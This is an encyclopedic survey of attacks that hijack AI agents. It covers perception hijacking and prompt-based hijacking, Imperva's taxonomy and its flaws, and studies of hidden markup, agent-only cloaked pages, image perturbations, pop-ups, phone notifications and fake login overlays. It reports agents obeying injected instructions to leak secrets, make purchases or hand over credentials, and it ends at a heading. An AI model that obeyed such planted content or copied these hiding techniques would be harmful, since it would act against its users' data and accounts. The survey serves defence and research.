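# Attacks on AI Agents: Perception Hijacking, Prompt-Based Hijacking and How Researchers Classify Them

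## How an AI agent reads, decides and acts

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by reading its surroundings and using tools. Besides replying with text as a chatbot does, it can search the web, open pages, fill in forms, run programs and send email, often inside accounts where its user is already logged in. It reads and acts on a lot of material that its user did not write, such as web pages, product listings, files and messages. Anyone who controls some of that material can therefore try to steer the agent. Agent hijacking means using such material to make an agent act for an attacker.

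Early research sorts these attacks into two groups. Perception hijacking manipulates what an agent sees or how it interacts with its environment. Prompt-based hijacking redirects an agent's reasoning with injected or altered language. Both depend on how agents normally work, above all on the cycle in which an agent takes in material and picks its next step.

### The agent loop

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent as a software system that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for example, by calling a function the model selected) and feeds the result back in the next prompt. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes how the harness, the code around the model, gives the model a view of a page and executes the model's decisions, such as clicks and form entries.

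*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) provides a notation for this cycle and a harmless example of it. A user asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The request is $u$, and the interaction history at step $t$ is $h_t$, which is empty at the start. Given $u$ and $h_1$, the model proposes a tool call $c_1$, such as a search of a delivery platform. The harness runs the search, and the platform returns an observation $o_1$, here a list of restaurants with their names, ratings and descriptive tags. The harness appends the call and the list to the history, which becomes $h_2$. The model then reads $u$ and $h_2$, finds that Honest Bowl is rated 4.5 and a rival, which the researchers named Attacker Noodles, is rated 3.9, and orders from Honest Bowl.

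The full record of such a run is a trajectory, $\tau = (u, c_1, o_1, \ldots, c_T, o_T, a_T)$, where $a_T$ is the final response or the consequential action, here the order. The noodle errand needs only one call before the order. If the agent also had to find a voucher code in the user's email, the trajectory would include another call and observation.

The agent sees only the listing, $o_1$, not the restaurants themselves. If the listing is wrong, the model will order from the wrong place even if its reasoning is faultless. The history may also be incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a ChatGPT conversation can become too long for the model to process. The software then shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

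Some agents, called computer-use agents, operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) split the same cycle into five steps for these agents. The agent captures the state of the screen, combines it with its instructions and memory, reasons about what to do, issues a command such as a click, and then observes the effect. The screen can change after the capture, for example if a button moves, but the agents the Microsoft researchers studied typically acted without looking again. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) treats this gap between checking and acting as a distinct vulnerability of browser agents.

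### Three views of a web page

An agent may receive a web page as a screenshot, as one of two textual descriptions, or as a mixture of these. One description is the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements that a browser builds from the page's code. The other is the accessibility tree, a reduced version of the DOM that browsers and operating systems produce for screen readers and similar aids. Iqbal observes that none of the three was designed for agents, because screenshots serve people, the DOM serves scripts, and the accessibility tree serves assistive technology.

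Page code is much longer than the accessibility tree for the same content. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a single form field, for a parcel's total weight, that takes more than a hundred lines of page code but only a few lines of accessibility tree. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows one wiki home page as code, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot. The code starts by declaring the character encoding, which no visitor sees. The tree reduces the page to numbered entries for headings, links and paragraphs, and the screenshot shows a welcome text under a row of links.

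An agent that works from the DOM can read more than its user can. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, place the open-source framework Browser Use in this group and note that page code can expose content that is hidden, off-screen or visually played down. Such an agent can find a button far down the page without scrolling, and can read a sentence that the page's styling hides from human visitors.

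The accessibility tree omits some of a page's content, and the harness usually omits more. *Region4Web* (2026) describes a common procedure in which software discards elements with no accessible content and writes each of the others as an indented line with an identifier, a role (link, heading, button), a name and a value. The standard version also discards unnamed wrapper elements, so items that are grouped on the page can end up in one flat list. A web form may also contain a hidden input, which, as Iqbal points out, is absent from the accessibility tree even though the browser submits it with the rest of the form. An agent can therefore submit a value it never read. Many sites also label their elements incompletely, more through neglect than intent, and *Building Browser Agents* gives this as the reason designers often combine the tree with a screenshot.

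Screenshots come closest to what a person sees. Kang and colleagues list OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents of Anthropic and Google among the products that rely on them. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test suite for computer-use agents, uses only screenshots in its main setting because every desktop, phone and website can supply one, while not every application exposes a clean description of its interface. The match with human sight is still imperfect, since the agent has to scroll and capture again to see what lies further down. It also clicks by screen coordinates, so the click lands on whatever is at that spot when the command arrives. Agents that read text name an element's identifier instead.

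Browsers stop code from one origin (roughly, the site that supplies it) from reading or altering another origin's content, but all three views lose the boundaries between origins. The harness flattens the page into one text or one image, so the model receives an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button together, with no reliable mark of who supplied each. Third parties such as advertisers and embedded services appear on 92% of web pages, according to figures Iqbal cites, and the median site among the thousand most visited includes 66 of them. The browser does not keep a full record of authorship either. It attributes whatever a third party's script writes into a page to the site itself, which misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements on the pages Iqbal crawled.

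### One context, separated by labels

The observation is then added to the agent's context, which holds everything the model reads. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe this context as a single continuous stream of tokens, the small units of text or image data that a model processes. The stream contains system instructions, the user's request, earlier dialogue, retrieved web pages and the model's own reasoning, divided only by role labels. In OpenAI's scheme, each message has one of five roles: system (OpenAI itself), developer (the firm that built the application), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. The noodle listing would arrive in a tool message, directly after the model's call for it.

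The labels are supposed to identify each source and show how much authority it has. Ye and colleagues write that tool outputs, which rank lowest, "should inform but not command". The agent may use the listing to learn that Honest Bowl has a rating of 4.5, but it should not follow an instruction in the listing to order from somewhere else.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that publish such rules in detail, state this rule slightly differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives tool messages, and quoted text inside other messages, no authority unless someone higher up delegates it. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the sources from system through developer and user down to tool, and lets a model follow a lower source where it does not conflict with a higher one. Read literally, the ranking is looser, since a model could follow any instruction on a web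 page that no higher source had ruled out, but the same post adds that models should ignore malicious instructions in tool output. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) classes tool results, documents and search results as "conversational inputs" and has the model treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should note their presence and then do what the user wants.

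The rule is harder to apply when a user delegates, for example by saying "follow the setup steps on our company wiki". An agent that refused would be useless. OpenAI allows the model to follow such instructions, but says it should ask before doing anything with serious consequences, in case an attacker has altered the wiki since the user last looked. A ban on obeying commands also doesn't settle how much an agent should believe what it reads. Anthropic asks the agent to use judgement, trusting a well-established programming tool more than an unreliable website. In the noodle errand, the agent has to let the ratings influence its choice, or it could not do the job.

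Role labels do not fully separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares language models with databases. Programmers can make a database engine keep a query separate from the data a visitor types into a form, so that the data never runs as a command. A language model has no such internal boundary, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and the role labels are among those tokens. Developers train models to respect the labels, which makes the models less likely to obey a stray command but does not rule it out. Ye and colleagues find that models often go by how a passage sounds rather than by its label.

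### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the confused deputy

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is the general name for attacks on this weak boundary. An injection is direct when the instruction arrives in the user's own input, and indirect when it arrives in outside content that the agent reads. David C gives an example of the indirect kind in which a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the system, and the victim is the recruiter, who does.

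NIST distinguishes direct from indirect attacks by who the attacker is. A direct attacker is the system's main user, and an indirect attacker is a third party who controls some resource the system consults. This nearly always gives the same result as classifying attacks by where the instruction enters the system. The results differ when an attacker tricks a user into copying text from a website and pasting it into a chat, because the instruction then enters through the user's message although someone else wrote it.

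NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's output, typically so that it will answer a request it would otherwise refuse. "Jailbreak" describes the attack's goal and "injection" describes how it reaches the model, so one attack can be both. NIST notes that third parties also use jailbreak techniques in indirect injections. Usually, though, a jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around the developer's rules, whereas agent hijacking is an outsider's attack on the user.

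Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper argued that applications blur the line between data and instructions when they retrieve outside material, and it classified the possible harms, including data theft, fraud, the spread of malware and manipulated answers. The researchers built mock applications that could search, read and send email, and store notes, and they also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. For Bing Chat, they used a browser sidebar that let the model read the open page, and hid their instructions in comments in the page's code. The model followed the instructions, in most cases for the rest of the session, even when the chat window would have filtered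 them out. Against Copilot, the injections lost much of their effect inside larger programs. These demonstrations on early systems showed that the attack was possible, but the paper did not measure success rates.

Computer security already had a term for an agent in this position: a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. A restaurant owner cannot place an order from a user's account, but the user's agent can, and if the owner's text persuades it to, the order goes through with the user's full authority. In a related attack, someone plants code on a web page, and websites have long defended against this by removing code from whatever visitors post. Iqbal explains that this defence fails against injected text because a sentence in plain English contains no code to remove and is harmless until an agent reads it. David C calls language models "inherently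 confusable". He argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. In the usual one for agent hijacking, the attacker controls some outside content but not the model, the user's request or the tools. NIST's taxonomy has a separate branch for attackers who corrupt a model's training data or internal parameters. Kariyappa and colleagues express the hijacking threat model as a substitution in which the attacker picks one component $f$ of an observation and replaces its value with a payload $p$, giving $\tilde{o}_t = o_t[f \leftarrow p]$ and leaving the rest unchanged. They also require that an outsider could plausibly write to $f$, as a merchant can write the tags on its own listing or a sender can write the body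 of an email. The attacker may try again with a new payload, but only in the same component.

Other researchers set wider limits on what the attacker can do. Jones and colleagues assume a remote attacker who can supply whole web pages, linked files, misleading interface elements or the error messages that a tool returns. They also assume that the agent works in a logged-in session that never asks the user to authenticate again. Iqbal assumes an attacker who controls part of a page on an otherwise trustworthy site, and excludes attacks that only make the agent fail at its task and attacks that could be carried out without the agent's help.

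An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal, is hard to interpret without knowing which of these attackers the researchers assumed. An attacker who can rearrange a whole page can make changes that a merchant who controls only one line of tags cannot. A defence that assumes an honest site owner is not guaranteed to work on a site that the attacker runs.

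## The division into perception hijacking and prompt-based hijacking

The security company Imperva set out this two-part division in *The Rise of Agentic AI*, a blog post on AI web agents. A repost credits it to Sarit Yerushalmi, and the vulnerability database Vulners lists the original as added on 30 June 2025. The post describes the field as in its early days and presents the two categories as a simplification. Its definitions are useful, but it gives no incident counts or success rates, so it cannot show how common either kind of attack is.

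### The two categories

Imperva uses "agent hijacking" for any attack that interferes with how an agent perceives information or makes decisions. The table closely paraphrases Imperva's descriptions of the two categories.

| | Perception and interface hijacking | Prompt-based hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Misleads or traps the agent by exploiting how it perceives its environment or interacts with it | Changes how the agent reasons by adding or altering natural-language input |
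| Targets | User interface, DOM, browser actions, context | Prompts, memory, task objectives |
| Example techniques | Inserting page elements, poisoning tooltips, spoofing buttons or domains | Prompt injection, memory poisoning, goal redirection |
| Attacker's goal | Force wrong actions, leak data, misdirect the task | Subvert the agent's behaviour, get past safeguards |

A tooltip is the short label that appears when a pointer rests on a button, and a poisoned tooltip contains text that the attacker wrote. A spoofed button or domain looks like a legitimate one. Memory poisoning plants content in an agent's memory to influence later tasks. Goal redirection changes what the agent is trying to do. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) calls this goal hijacking and gives the example of an agent that is meant to summarise a document but also includes advertisements.

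Imperva describes perception hijacking in three stages. First, the attacker alters the page, for instance by replacing a legitimate link with a malicious one. This sometimes requires a flaw that lets an outsider store code on the site, but the formatting options a forum offers all its users can be enough. Next, the altered elements confuse the agent about what the page contains. Finally, the agent clicks expecting one result and gets another, such as a visit to a site the attacker runs. The agent's task need not change. An agent asked to find the answer to a programming question is still looking for that answer when it follows the malicious link.

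Imperva's name for the middle stage, "visual confusion", is too narrow. Browser Use, the agent in Imperva's demonstrations, works from page code, so an altered element can mislead it even if the screen looks normal to a person.

Imperva lists no stages for prompt-based hijacking. The attacker hides crafted text in parts of a page that the agent will read, and the text alters the agent's reasoning without changing its code.

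In one of the four demonstrations, a comment on a cloned question-and-answer forum sent Browser Use to a malicious site. In the other three, instructions hidden in a fake login page made it play a video, buy goods from a shop where the user was already logged in, and send local secrets to the attacker's server. Imperva does not report how many attempts it made, so the videos show that the attacks can work but not how often. The attacker's goal does not reliably identify the category of attack. The purchase and the theft of secrets both came from injected prompts, but Imperva lists "force wrong actions" and "leak data" as goals of perception hijacking.

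### Why the two kinds occur together

An outsider who wants to give a browser agent an instruction must first get it onto a page, whether in visible text, a hidden element or a tooltip. Imperva concludes that attackers deliver prompt injections by manipulating what the agent perceives, and that prompt injection rarely occurs in browser agents without this manipulation. "Rarely" is best read as a claim about how such agents are built, since Imperva's post gives no figures on frequency.

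Academic work supports the point about construction. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes how attackers steer a web agent through page content, such as user comments and forum posts. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) classifies indirect prompt injection as a cross-layer attack, one that starts where the agent takes in outside content and spreads to its goals.

Imperva calls control of the interface "often" a prerequisite for a successful injection, but the attacker can need very little control. *Mind the Web* reports that instructions in ordinary language are sufficient, without injected code or special privileges on the site. If someone posts a comment containing an instruction, every button and link on the page still works as before. The agent also perceives the page accurately, because the comment really is there. The attack succeeds because the agent obeys the comment, which is hard to call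 a failure of perception.

Prompt-based hijacking also depends on perception, because an injected prompt has to reach the agent through something it perceives. Perception hijacking can work without any prompt, as with a spoofed button.

A defence against one kind of attack can miss the other, which is the best argument for Imperva's conclusion that defences must cover both an agent's internal reasoning and its external senses. A model that has learned to refuse injected commands can still be fooled by a spoofed button, which contains no command to refuse, and checking that links lead where they appear to lead won't catch an instruction in a comment. Kariyappa and colleagues give the example of an agent sent to order noodles. If the owner of a restaurant called Attacker Noodles writes an explicit order to buy there into the tags on its listing, a guardrail that reviews the agent's actions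 can block the purchase because the attempt to take control is visible. If the owner instead uses the tags to claim that the platform rates the restaurant 4.9, the agent picks it as the highest-rated option, and the guardrail approves the order because it appears to match the user's request.

Imperva's list of protections includes better prompting, filters for malicious instructions and agents that refuse risky actions. It also recommends giving agents as few privileges as possible, isolating them from the rest of the computer, monitoring them, and having a person approve steps such as spending money or deleting data. These measures either look for bad instructions and risky behaviour or limit the damage, but none specifically checks that the page is what it appears to be.

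### Problems with the definitions

The main difficulty is that Imperva defines the two categories by different criteria. It defines perception hijacking mostly by the channel under attack, meaning the page, the interface or the browser, and prompt-based hijacking by the faculty affected, which is the agent's reasoning. An attack can therefore belong to both categories.

The two categories overlap. Imperva lists poisoned tooltips as a technique of perception hijacking but also names tooltips as a place where attackers hide prompts, so an instruction in a tooltip meets both definitions. The targets overlap too. "Context" appears in the perception column, but an agent's context includes its prompts, its task and whatever it has retrieved from memory, which are the targets in the prompt-based column.

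The two kinds of attack in the noodle case differ in how the text works, since the agent follows the command but believes the false rating. The channel alone cannot separate them, because both texts sit in the same field of the same listing. The faculty affected cannot separate them either, because the false rating is also natural language that changes what the agent concludes, so on a literal reading of the definition it would count as prompt-based hijacking. It therefore helps to record an attack's route and mechanism separately. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a later taxonomy with eight classes, has a similar rule, under which an attack counts as memory poisoning only if the poisoned memory is indispensable to it and is more than a route for delivering instructions.

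Each category also combines things that can fail separately. The first combines seeing the screen with clicking on it. Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, give an example from an Android phone that involves no attacker. An agent looks at the screen and decides to send a message, but a call comes in before it taps, and the tap answers the phone instead. The agent had seen the screen correctly and chosen a sensible action, so only the tap went wrong. The researchers showed that a hostile app can cause this mismatch deliberately, and reported that attacks misdirecting a single action succeeded every time across the six agents they tested.

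Qian and colleagues divide the attacks differently from Imperva. They group deceptive buttons with indirect prompt injection because both change the agent's decision, and they classify the misdirected tap separately because the decision stays sound. Neither a filter on what the agent reads nor a monitor of its reasoning would detect a misdirected tap, since the content is not deceptive and the reasoning is not at fault. Imperva's definition of perception hijacking includes the agent's interaction with its environment, but its advice to protect "internal reasoning" and "external senses" does not cover the moment when the agent acts.

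There is still a case for keeping seeing and clicking in one category. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) examines agents that receive both a screenshot and a structured list of the elements on the page, in cases where the two conflict. The researchers kept the model the same and changed only the form in which it had to express its action. The model followed the list over the screenshot at a rate of 0.11 when it gave screen coordinates and 0.98 when it named an element by its text label. How an agent expresses its actions can therefore affect whether it relies on the screenshot or the list. Jones and colleagues also use one class, "perception–execution mismatch", for agents that act on an outdated picture of the screen and agents that act on a manipulated one.

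Prompt-based hijacking is the looser of the two categories. Imperva's three example techniques for it mix a method (prompt injection), a place where an attacker can put something (memory) and a result (a redirected goal). All three could describe a single attack, in which the agent stores an injected prompt in memory and the prompt later changes its goal. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) divides an agent into perception, memory, decision and action. In that model, user prompts and web content enter through perception, while the record of past interactions belongs to memory, so the targets Imperva groups together fall in different parts of the system.

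These objections matter less if a developer uses the scheme only as a checklist. Imperva's stated aim is modest, to keep things simple and make clearer where and how an attacker can take over an agent, and the scheme does that well. A developer who uses it will ask who can change what the agent reads or clicks, and then what the model would do with a sentence written there. A developer who has heard only of prompt injection will tend to ask just the second question. Overlap between the categories does little harm in a checklist, since the developer still finds an attack that is listed under both, but it does more harm in measurement. If two studies each compared the success rates of perception hijacking and prompt-based hijacking, and one counted poisoned tooltips as perception hijacking while the other counted them as prompt-based, their results would not be comparable.

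### Other meanings of the terms

Other researchers use similar terms differently, including the umbrella term "agent hijacking". NIST defines it more narrowly than Imperva does, as indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. That definition excludes a spoofed button that contains no instructions, which Imperva treats as a standard case of agent hijacking.

The meaning of "perception" varies more. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people respond to agents that deceive them, describes prompt injection as the most studied attack on an agent's perception and lists attacks on memory and on tools separately. *Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the stage of the agent's work at which they strike: the user's query, the plan, the action or the observation. It uses "External Observation Hijacking" for indirect prompt injection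 through web pages, emails and tool outputs, which strikes at the observation stage. In both papers, perception or observation is the point where the attack enters, so most of what Imperva calls prompt-based hijacking of web agents would fall under perception.

*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* comes closer to Imperva's usage. It counts an agent as hijacked when the agent follows false page structure instead of what the screen shows, with no command involved.

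Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) has "hijacking an AI agent's perception" in its subtitle, but its attacker is in a much stronger position, with software already running on the user's computer. That software replaces the results that the browser sends back to the agent, so the web pages themselves may contain nothing malicious. In the test, on Anthropic's Claude Desktop, the user had four tabs open and Claude reported only two, both fabricated. Anthropic regarded the attack as outside the boundary it defends, because someone with that much access to a computer can do equal or greater harm by conventional means.

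In Preamble's tests, Claude accepted false claims from the forged pages and produced false summaries, but across dozens of attempts it refused commands in the same pages to run code on the user's machine. Preamble tested one product with a limited set of attacks, so other attacks might still succeed.

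## Deceiving an agent through page code and the screen

Preamble's attacker needed software on the victim's computer to give Claude a false view of its browser tabs. An attacker without that access can still exploit differences between what a person and an agent perceive. The attacker can place text in page code that the browser never displays. On a screen, the agent and the person see much the same picture, so the attacker uses details too faint for a person to notice, or deceptions that a person would recognise but the agent does not.

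### Hidden markup

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, uses the name "content injection" for attacks that hide commands where software will read them but people will not. Content injection is the one of the paper's six classes of attack that targets perception. Its four types are hidden markup, pages served only to agents, instructions concealed in media files, and text masked by formatting syntax. All four also carry an injected prompt or other input designed to control the model. In Imperva's terms, the attacker hijacks perception to deliver a prompt.

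Hidden markup is the simplest type. Web pages have many places for text that browsers don't display, including comments in the code, metadata that describes the page, and labels meant for screen readers. A page's styling can also make ordinary text transparent or move it outside the visible area. Whether an agent reads this text depends on how it views the page. A comment never appears in a screenshot, but a screen-reader label can appear in the accessibility tree. Franklin and colleagues cite work by Johnson and colleagues (2025) in which text planted in a page's code hijacked agents that read this tree, making them disclose login credentials and click on advertisements. They also cite Xiong and colleagues (2025), who used a font file altered to change which shapes the browser draws for which characters, so the model reads a different sentence from the one a person sees.

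Franklin and colleagues' main figure for hidden markup comes from a study of 280 static web pages, in which injected instructions altered 15 to 29% of summaries. In that study, *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025), Verma and Yadav built 282 pages, including blogs, product listings and privacy policies. Half were clean, and the others each contained an instruction in one of eight hiding places, chosen at random. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B received each page's full code and visible text and wrote a one-paragraph summary. The researchers then judged by hand whether the hidden instruction had influenced the summary. Among 140 injected pages, they counted 41 successes for Llama 4 Scout (29%) and 22 for Gemma (16%). The 15 to 29% range therefore applies only to the injected pages.

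The attacks worked from only four hiding places: the description in a page's metadata, comments, fully transparent text, and script elements. None worked through screen-reader labels, which Franklin and colleagues mention when they cite the study. The study also tested something milder than agent hijacking, since the models had no tools to misuse. In the paper's most detailed example, the hidden text made the model write its summary in the style of a pirate. Both models are now old and received raw page code, which many agents don't receive. The results show that a model may follow instructions its user can't see, but the success rates don't apply to agents that receive the page in a different form.

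People do put such text on real websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed about 15,300 injected prompts, or roughly one for every 78,000 URLs. Most were hidden from human visitors. An agent would rarely encounter one on a random page, but an attacker can choose pages that agents are likely to visit.

### Pages served only to agents

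A suspicious user could find hidden text in the page's code. With the second type of attack, dynamic cloaking, a user who opens the same address receives a clean page. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how this could work. A user asks an agent to research some products, and the agent visits the attacker's site. The server examines the visitor's browser settings, network address, behaviour and any traces of automation software. If the visitor appears to be an agent, the server returns a page that looks the same as the normal one but contains hidden instructions. In this scenario, the agent then drops the research task and sends data from the user's computer to the attacker.

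Cloaking of this kind appears to be rare on popular sites. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) compared what 4,705 of the most visited sites returned to declared AI agents and to an ordinary browser in October 2026. They fetched each page under 16 names, changing only the line of the request that identifies the visitor. They also fetched it repeatedly as Chrome to measure how much it changed on its own. When they identified themselves as OpenAI's fetcher, 74% of sites returned the same page, 21% refused the request and 5% returned an altered page. Most of the alterations were not specific to AI, since 2.9% of sites also returned altered pages to an unknown bot.

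Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that the browser did not receive. Two of these served documentation for coding agents, and a third added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, gave AI visitors a page with sponsored text from a bank, which neither people nor Google's search crawler received. An agent could therefore base its answer on advertising without its user knowing.

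The survey would have missed some cloaked pages. It compared the pages returned to visits made with the same software, so a server that recognises agents by their software, as in Zychlinski's scenario, would have treated both visits alike. A site built to trap agents is also unlikely to be among the web's most popular. Attackers may not need cloaking, though. Chen, Chen and Karray found 77 sites whose pages for AI visitors contained wording typical of text addressed to models, and 76 of them sent the same text to ordinary browsers.

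### Media files and formatting

Franklin and colleagues' third type hides instructions in the data of an image or sound file. It covers two different methods. Classical steganography hides a message in tiny changes to an image's colour values. The recipient needs a program to extract the message, so this is a weak attack on a model that only views the image. In adversarial perturbation, the attacker computes a slight distortion that makes a model respond in a chosen way. The evidence for this second method is firmer. Franklin and colleagues cite Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2023), who altered images and recordings so that a model, when asked a harmless question about the file, gave the attacker's chosen output. People would not readily notice the changes.

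These attacks also work on commercial models whose internal parameters the attacker cannot inspect. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports a high success rate for prompts delivered through images to both open and commercial frontier models. The models reproduced exact outputs that correspond to harmful actions, even though the user's request was harmless. Some text injections that failed on their own also worked when an image was added.

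The fourth type, syntactic masking, relies on the rules of formatting languages such as Markdown and LaTeX. A security filter may check a link's address but not its clickable text, which also enters the agent's context. Franklin and colleagues concede that this type has received little empirical study. Their main example is Keuper (2025), who showed that researchers can add white or tiny text to their papers that survives conversion from PDF to Markdown. Models that reviewed the papers obeyed the text and became much more likely to recommend acceptance. This case is arguably closer to hidden markup, since colour and size hide the words.

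*Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of models that screen websites for phishing, gives a better example of an attack that relies on syntax. The attacker adds text that resembles the markers at the end of a document. A browser follows strict rules and ignores the imitation, but a model may treat the untrusted page as finished and give whatever comes next higher authority. The mistake resembles role confusion, in which a model infers the source of a passage from how it sounds.

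### Pop-ups, messages and emails on the screen

An attacker has to put something on the screen to deceive an agent that works only from screenshots. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) ran an early test of this in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*. They added pop-ups to 50 easy computer tasks and 72 easy web tasks, taken from the existing test suites OSWorld and VisualWebArena respectively. Each pop-up contained a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click and a label that made it look like a button. If the agent also read the accessibility tree, the pop-up had a matching description there. An attacker could place something similar by buying advertising space or sending a clickable image by email.

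Five leading models of the time clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps in which one appeared, averaged over models and test settings. The attack reduced agents' task completion rate by 47%. When the share of steps with a click was low, the share of tasks with at least one click was often several times higher. A single click can send a user to a malicious site, though the software in these tests ignored the clicks.

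The attacker in the main test also knew a great deal, including the user's request. When a model had to guess the request from the screen, the click rate fell from 93% to 54% for GPT-4 Turbo working from OSWorld screenshots, and from 62% to 8% for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. An advertiser who knows nothing about the user would probably get click rates closer to the lower figures.

Zhang, Yu and Yang also read the reasoning that agents wrote before each click. In most of the successful attacks they annotated, the reasoning contained signs of the attack, such as the pop-up's coordinates. But in some cases the agent correctly explained that it needed to fill in a particular field and then clicked where the pop-up had directed it, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the attack.

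*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) follows attacks beyond the first click. Its 306 test cases use working imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. In each case, the user gives the agent a harmless task, such as summarising the news, and the agent encounters a visible instruction to do something else. The instruction appears as a pop-up advertisement on the first three sites and as a message or an email on the others. More than half the cases ask the agent both to leak private data and to make an unauthorised change, such as deleting a file. The benchmark reports how often agents attempted the attacker's task and how often they completed it. Three language models judge each outcome by majority vote. The vote matched human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completion.

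Cao and colleagues ran six models in the Browser Use framework and two in Anthropic's computer-use framework, which also gives the model access to files and commands. On the shopping, travel and news sites, the Browser Use agents attempted the attacker's task in at least about 95% of cases, and their completion rates ranged from 49% to 100%. In Anthropic's framework, completion rates on the five platforms ranged from 0 to 51%. The researchers attribute the difference to Anthropic's safety training and an extra layer of protection.

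The results only partly support that explanation. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the one model tested in both frameworks, completed 100% of the attacks on the Amazon imitation in Browser Use and 32% in Anthropic's framework. On the messaging service, it completed more in Anthropic's framework (46%) than in Browser Use (17%). The frameworks were also tested on different cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the protections.

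Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attack in 97% of cases when the user's task was to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the task was to summarise them. Replying involves sending messages, so an instruction to send something looks like part of the task. Cao and colleagues say that a person would easily spot these prompts, but they assume that nobody is watching while the agent works.

### Notifications and false screens on phones

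On Android phones, hidden page code is much less useful to an attacker. *MobileProbe* (2026) explains that Android isolates apps from each other, so an ordinary third party usually cannot insert invisible markup into someone else's app. But an outsider can send a text message, which the phone will display over whatever app the agent is using.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, using 61 easy tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark for phone agents. They sent notifications telling the agent to believe that its task was finished. In one version of the attack, the notifications arrived while the agent was observing the screen. In another, they arrived while the model was choosing an action, which took 3 to 12 seconds on average, so the agent acted on a screen that had since changed. A third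 version combined both timings. Qian and colleagues' misdirected tap also exploits the delay while the model chooses an action.

The paper's highest attack success rate, 93%, came from the combined attack on GLM-4V-Plus, a weak model that had completed only 13% of its tasks without any attack. The model ran in an agent that read both screenshots and a text description of the screen. The result for GPT-4o in the same agent is more informative because GPT-4o completed 61% of its tasks without an attack. The combined attack succeeded in 72% of its tasks, and its task success rate fell to 20%.

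Results from weak agents can be misleading. A text-only agent using GLM-4V-Plus completed 3% of tasks normally but 16% under the combined attack, because the false message stopped it from repeating itself after it had done the work. Attackers can also have a low success rate because the agent is too limited to carry out what they want. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark that places injections in real Android apps, therefore separates successful defences from stalled runs and from failures caused by the agent's lack of ability.

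Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, assume a stronger attacker, whose malicious app is already on the victim's phone. They examined five open-source frameworks in which a program on a computer controls an Android phone through a channel meant for developers. They devised seven attacks and ran each 20 times per agent. Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of them. Three attacks alter what appears on the screen, and the others tamper with screenshot files or abuse the channels that carry text and commands between the agent and the phone.

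In the first screen attack, the malicious app covers the display with text too faint for a person to notice. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read the faintest version in at least 18 of 20 trials. The second attack puts text in the parts of the image that a phone's rounded corners or camera cutout hide from its owner, and all the agents read it. A related test on tampered screenshots hid an app's icon in colour differences so slight that people saw a plain white image, but the models recognised the icon. This is better evidence that instructions can be hidden from people in images than a message that needs a separate decoder would be.

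These tests measured whether agents read the text, not whether they obeyed it. The faint text in the main trials was a neutral phrase, and the corner attack counted as successful if the agent recognised the words. In a separate demonstration, the researchers used faint text to delay AppAgent's next screenshot, altered that screenshot before the agent received it, and ended up running a command on the computer that controlled the phone. This shows that a complete attack is possible, but the paper gives no success rate for the full sequence.

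In the third screen attack, the researchers measured a harmful action directly. They asked each agent to log in to the messaging app WeChat. When WeChat opened, the malicious app covered it with a copy of its login screen, and every agent entered the user's credentials in all 20 trials. The false screen looked like the login step the user's task required and contained no instruction to reveal a password. The agents had no reliable way to tell which app had drawn it.

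Zhang, Xie and colleagues did not test iPhone agents or the assistants that phone makers build into their devices. Someone who installs apps only from a carefully vetted store is at less risk, since every attack in the main tests depends on the malicious app.

### The visual confused deputy

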